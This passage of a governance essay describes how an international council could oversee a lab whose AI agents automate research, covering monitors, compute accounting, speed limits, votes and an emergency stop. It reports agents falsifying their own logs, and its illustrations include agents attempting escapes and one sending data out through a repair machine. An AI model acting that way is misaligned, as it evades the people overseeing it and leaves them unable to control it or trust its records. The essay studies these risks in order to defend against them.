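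OpenAI has started to apply its own proposal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubts that the proposal is sufficient, but considers it "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carries it out in full.

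### Technical review

The council's technical office has four weeks to check the file. It repeats the lab's tests where it can, tries to break the safeguards, and makes its own estimate of the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a separate team estimate the risk, since people who want a programme to go ahead may be biased. At every checkpoint, that team would put a rough probability on each bad outcome. She admits that there is no well-established method for doing this, so delegates should examine the office's method before they consider its estimate.

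Management had tested its monitor on escape attempts written by the lab's own staff. The office has AI agents invent new ones, and the monitor catches only 90% of them rather than 99%. At that rate it would miss about 220 attempts in six months instead of 22, and the expected number of escapes would rise from 0.2 to about two. The office asks for a second monitor, built by a different team on a different model. If it also catches 90%, and its misses are independent of the first monitor's, the two together would catch 99%.

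The office can't read 120,000 runs a day, so it has to use AI for some of this work. Clymer and colleagues warn developers against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Using a model from another developer and having its own staff read a random sample of runs reduces this problem but doesn't fully solve it.

Lab employees who disagree with management's file can also go to the office. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that both records and resolves disputes. A representative speaks for the employee, who stays anonymous, and a panel with technical expertise rules on the complaint. In this case an engineer warns that the agents' cluster shares a file server with the lab's ordinary network, and the panel tells management to separate them before the vote.

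The office sends the delegates its findings and a list of conditions. It leaves the yes or no to the governments.

### Counting the votes

MacAskill divides the project's equity, and with it the votes, into four blocks. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. He reserves 10% for countries in good standing, which have agreed to stop training their own frontier models, and leaves 23% for later investors. Companies may buy some of that 23%, but only countries can vote.

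Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. For major decisions, the main text of the note requires two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only the two-thirds vote. This looks like an oversight, since MacAskill presents the draft as a more detailed version of the same proposal, but the difference would change some results. The table assumes that every share votes and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares of about 1.9% each.

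| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, draft treaty | Major decision, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The United States and seven other founders | About 65% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
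| The United States, four other founders and most later members | About 80% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The first two rows show that the United States alone can pass an ordinary decision or block a major one. The nine founders together reach 67%, barely above the 66.7% they need, so if one small founder refused, the other eight would need support from non-founding members.

The illustration follows the last row. Four founders vote against the programme because they think 15% of the lab's compute is too much. They hold less than 8% of the votes, and under the draft treaty the programme would start anyway. The main text lets any four founders stop it, so management has to negotiate. Management lowers its request to 10%, one of the four changes its vote, and the application passes with six founders in favour.

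A bigger gap in the rules is that MacAskill doesn't specify whether unsold shares, or shares that companies own, count towards the total. He would sell the investors' 23% in stages. If neither kind counts, only 77% of the equity can vote when the lab opens, and the American 52% is 67.5% of that. The United States could then pass any major decision under the draft treaty even if every other member opposed it. Under the main text, it would still need five other founders. Small members who care about this vote should insist on the founders' test and on a clear definition of the total.

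### Conditions the lab can measure

The council attaches conditions to its approval. Each needs a measurement that somebody other than management can check.

**Compute.** AI-run research may use up to 10% of the lab's GPU-hours, or 100 million a year. The cluster's scheduling software records who or what proposed each job. A job counts as AI-run if no person proposed it, or if a person picked it from an agent's list. A separate account lists training runs for new models and the share of each recipe that came from agents. IFP wants companies to disclose how they divide compute between AI-designed and human-designed experiments, which would require similar records. As software improves, though, the same cap will allow more research.

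**Speed.** Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, propose that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. The paper's 22 authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls this a "speed limit on capabilities growth" in its summary of the same title. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists a monthly limit and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability among the possible restrictions. None of the three proposes a number for the limit.

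The council in the illustration allows software efficiency to double at most twice in six months. Every month, the technical office trains a small reference model with the old recipe and the new one and compares how much compute each needs to reach the same score. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, which starts from full automation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. On that schedule, the lab would stay just within the limit for about ten and a half months, then exceed it during the fourth doubling.

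Efficiency is only part of capability, though, because a new method might leave training costs unchanged and still produce a model that can do things the old one couldn't. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how to weigh this kind of progress against gains in efficiency. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want capability limits that rely on perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text.

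OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A council can compare and verify scores more easily, since it oversees one lab and its own staff can run the test. But recipe agents might well improve the model's reasoning without changing its perplexity, so the office also uses private tests that the agents never see. If any of these measures passes its limit, the lab may keep the new model but may not use it for research until the council meets.

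**Isolation.** Chan and colleagues suggest that some tests and uses of automated research systems should take place on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. OpenAI now thinks that frontier models should train without live internet access. It runs them inside virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. The council uses the same kind of test. A team of agents attacks the facility for one week a month, and any success suspends the approval. The auditors also list every way data can enter or leave, including on repair staff's laptops. Some routes will always remain, because the lab has to bring in data and take out finished models.

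**Human sign-off.** A named person must approve each change before it enters the next model, any test above 50,000 GPU-hours, any new access for an agent, and any alteration to the monitors or the private tests. If one test in a thousand produces a change worth keeping, the agents put forward about 120 changes a day. Ten reviewers could spend 40 minutes on each, but only four minutes if the agents improved and put forward 1,200 a day. To check whether the reviewers are reading the changes, the auditors add 20 bad ones to the queue each month and count how many are approved. If more than one gets through, the lab has to slow the agents down or hire more reviewers.

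The remaining conditions come from Clymer and colleagues, whose paper recommends four minimum safeguards for companies that automate their research.

| Safeguard | How the council measures it |
|---|---|
| Staff understand the safety-critical details of how the lab trains and tests its models | Auditors choose ten recent changes a month and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help |
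| The lab can detect agents that seriously misuse compute | Auditors start unauthorised jobs in secret and record how many the lab finds, and how fast |
| The lab quickly tells its home government about new, potentially catastrophic risks | Hours between discovery and a message to all nine founders |
| Security prevents outsiders, staff and AI systems from stealing critical software | Outside specialists try to steal a dummy model |

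Clymer and colleagues intended the last two safeguards for a later stage, when agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute or human help. They describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. A council could reasonably ask for all four safeguards at the start, because it may not recognise the later stage when it arrives. But Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a lab that began in January couldn't meet these conditions by March. The founders would have to build them into the lab from the beginning.

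### Auditors, accounts and logs

Six of the council's auditors work inside the lab with the same access as employees. They report to the technical office, not to the director, and move on after a year or two so that they don't come to think like the staff they supervise. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent auditors or supervisors in some AI companies, and point to the US nuclear and banking regulators as models. IFP would have CAISI staff work inside the companies so that the government knows about major research projects and internal uses.

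The compute account is their most reliable tool. They know how many GPUs the lab has and therefore how many GPU-hours are available, and the lab has to record each one as training, staff experiments, agent research, repairs or idle time. Electricity meters provide a cross-check. A gap of one per cent in a billion GPU-hours would be enough to keep about 1,100 GPUs busy all year, or more than 500 agents at two GPUs each, so the lab has to explain any gap above a tenth of a per cent within a day.

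The account records how much compute an agent used, and the logs record what it did. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of all agent activity in reinforcement learning, tests and internal use. Its agents falsified some of their own records in July, so no agent at the multinational lab can write to its own log, and the lab keeps a second copy at a site in another member state. OpenAI also gives staff a deadline to respond to high-priority alerts and automatically pauses the affected training run if nobody responds in time.

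Once a month the delegates would receive two pages of figures. Chan and colleagues propose suitable indicators, including the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of efficiency gains, and incidents with internal systems, and they also want to know how a lab decides to widen its internal use of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse sensibly proposes that staff should have to report a capability at a level well below the one at which they must stop. Delegates would then hear of a problem while they still had time to discuss it.

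### When a stronger model takes over

The approval covers one named model and lasts six months. In June the lab finishes the next model, which the agents helped to design, and management wants it to take over the research. Switching models is effectively starting a new programme, so it needs a new safety case.

Reviews could easily come due faster than the council can meet. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 the companies' frameworks required new tests after every doubling of effective compute at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. If software improvements alone doubled effective compute every two months, a lab that used OpenAI's interval would need a review every two months.

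The delegates deal with this by deciding some cases in advance. They use the if-then form of IFP's proposed guidelines, which would also cover human oversight and the division of resources between capabilities and safety. IFP doesn't want to bind anyone to its guidelines now, but a council can make its own rules binding on management. In March the delegates agreed to these:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
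| The new model stays within the speed limit, the monitors still catch 99% of planted attempts, and there has been no serious incident | The technical office renews the approval for six months and informs the council |
| The lab exceeds the speed limit | The agents stop choosing experiments, and their GPUs go to safety research until the council votes |
| The monitors catch less than 99% of the new model's attempts | The old model continues the research, and the new one stays out of it |
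| An agent gets out of the facility, or auditors find an unauthorised training run | All agents stop, and only a council vote can restart them |
| Management wants more compute or wider access for the agents | Management submits a new application |

The technical office decides which row applies, because management could otherwise renew its own approval based on a survey of its staff. If the delegates dislike a renewal, they can call a vote to end it.

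The row on monitors is likely to matter most. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for crossing its first capability limit to focus on whether people can still monitor a model, since it has found that this gets harder as models improve. In the illustration, the monitors catch only 96% of the new model's attempts because it explains less of what it is doing. The lab therefore keeps using the old model for seven more weeks while staff improve the monitors. The programme continues without ministers having to meet in person.

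### Emergency stop

At 2:10 on a Saturday morning in August, a monitor raises an alert because an agent has found a way to send data through a machine that the repair staff use. Nobody responds within 30 minutes, so the affected runs pause automatically. An engineer logs in at 2:55, sees other agents trying the same route, and stops all 5,000.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run without permission by going through one contact person. That person would have no dealings with the model while on duty, so that it couldn't talk them out of the halt. Staff would then have to justify the halt to the internal compliance and risk teams within the hour, and to the board and a senior official within several more hours if the threat looked credible. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. An employee could sabotage the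 project by halting training without good reason, but the need for senior approval after the first hour limits the damage.

The lab also has to be able to reach nine governments, even on a weekend. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The lab has a duty officer in each capital and tests the system with drills, so that no warning ends up in a public inbox, as OpenAI's message to Australia did.

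MacAskill would also give every founder access to a kill switch, but a founder could use it to halt the lab until its demands were met. In the illustration, a single founder's stop therefore lapses after 72 hours unless two others support it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an air-gapped data centre rules out a remote shutdown, so even the president would have to act through a person on site. Each founder could station an official at every data centre and authorise them to cut the power.

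Staff investigate while the agents are off. OpenAI's guidelines call for experiments to find the root cause, early notice to any outsiders who may have been harmed, and public disclosure of the findings once the investigation ends. In this case the agent sent out fragments of test results but no part of the model.

To restart the agents, management needs another vote under the same rules as in March, so either the United States or any four founders can block it. By then the register has shown that 31 changes from the agents involved are already in a model that has been training for three weeks. The delegates must decide whether that run can continue while staff check the changes or the lab has to start it again without those changes.
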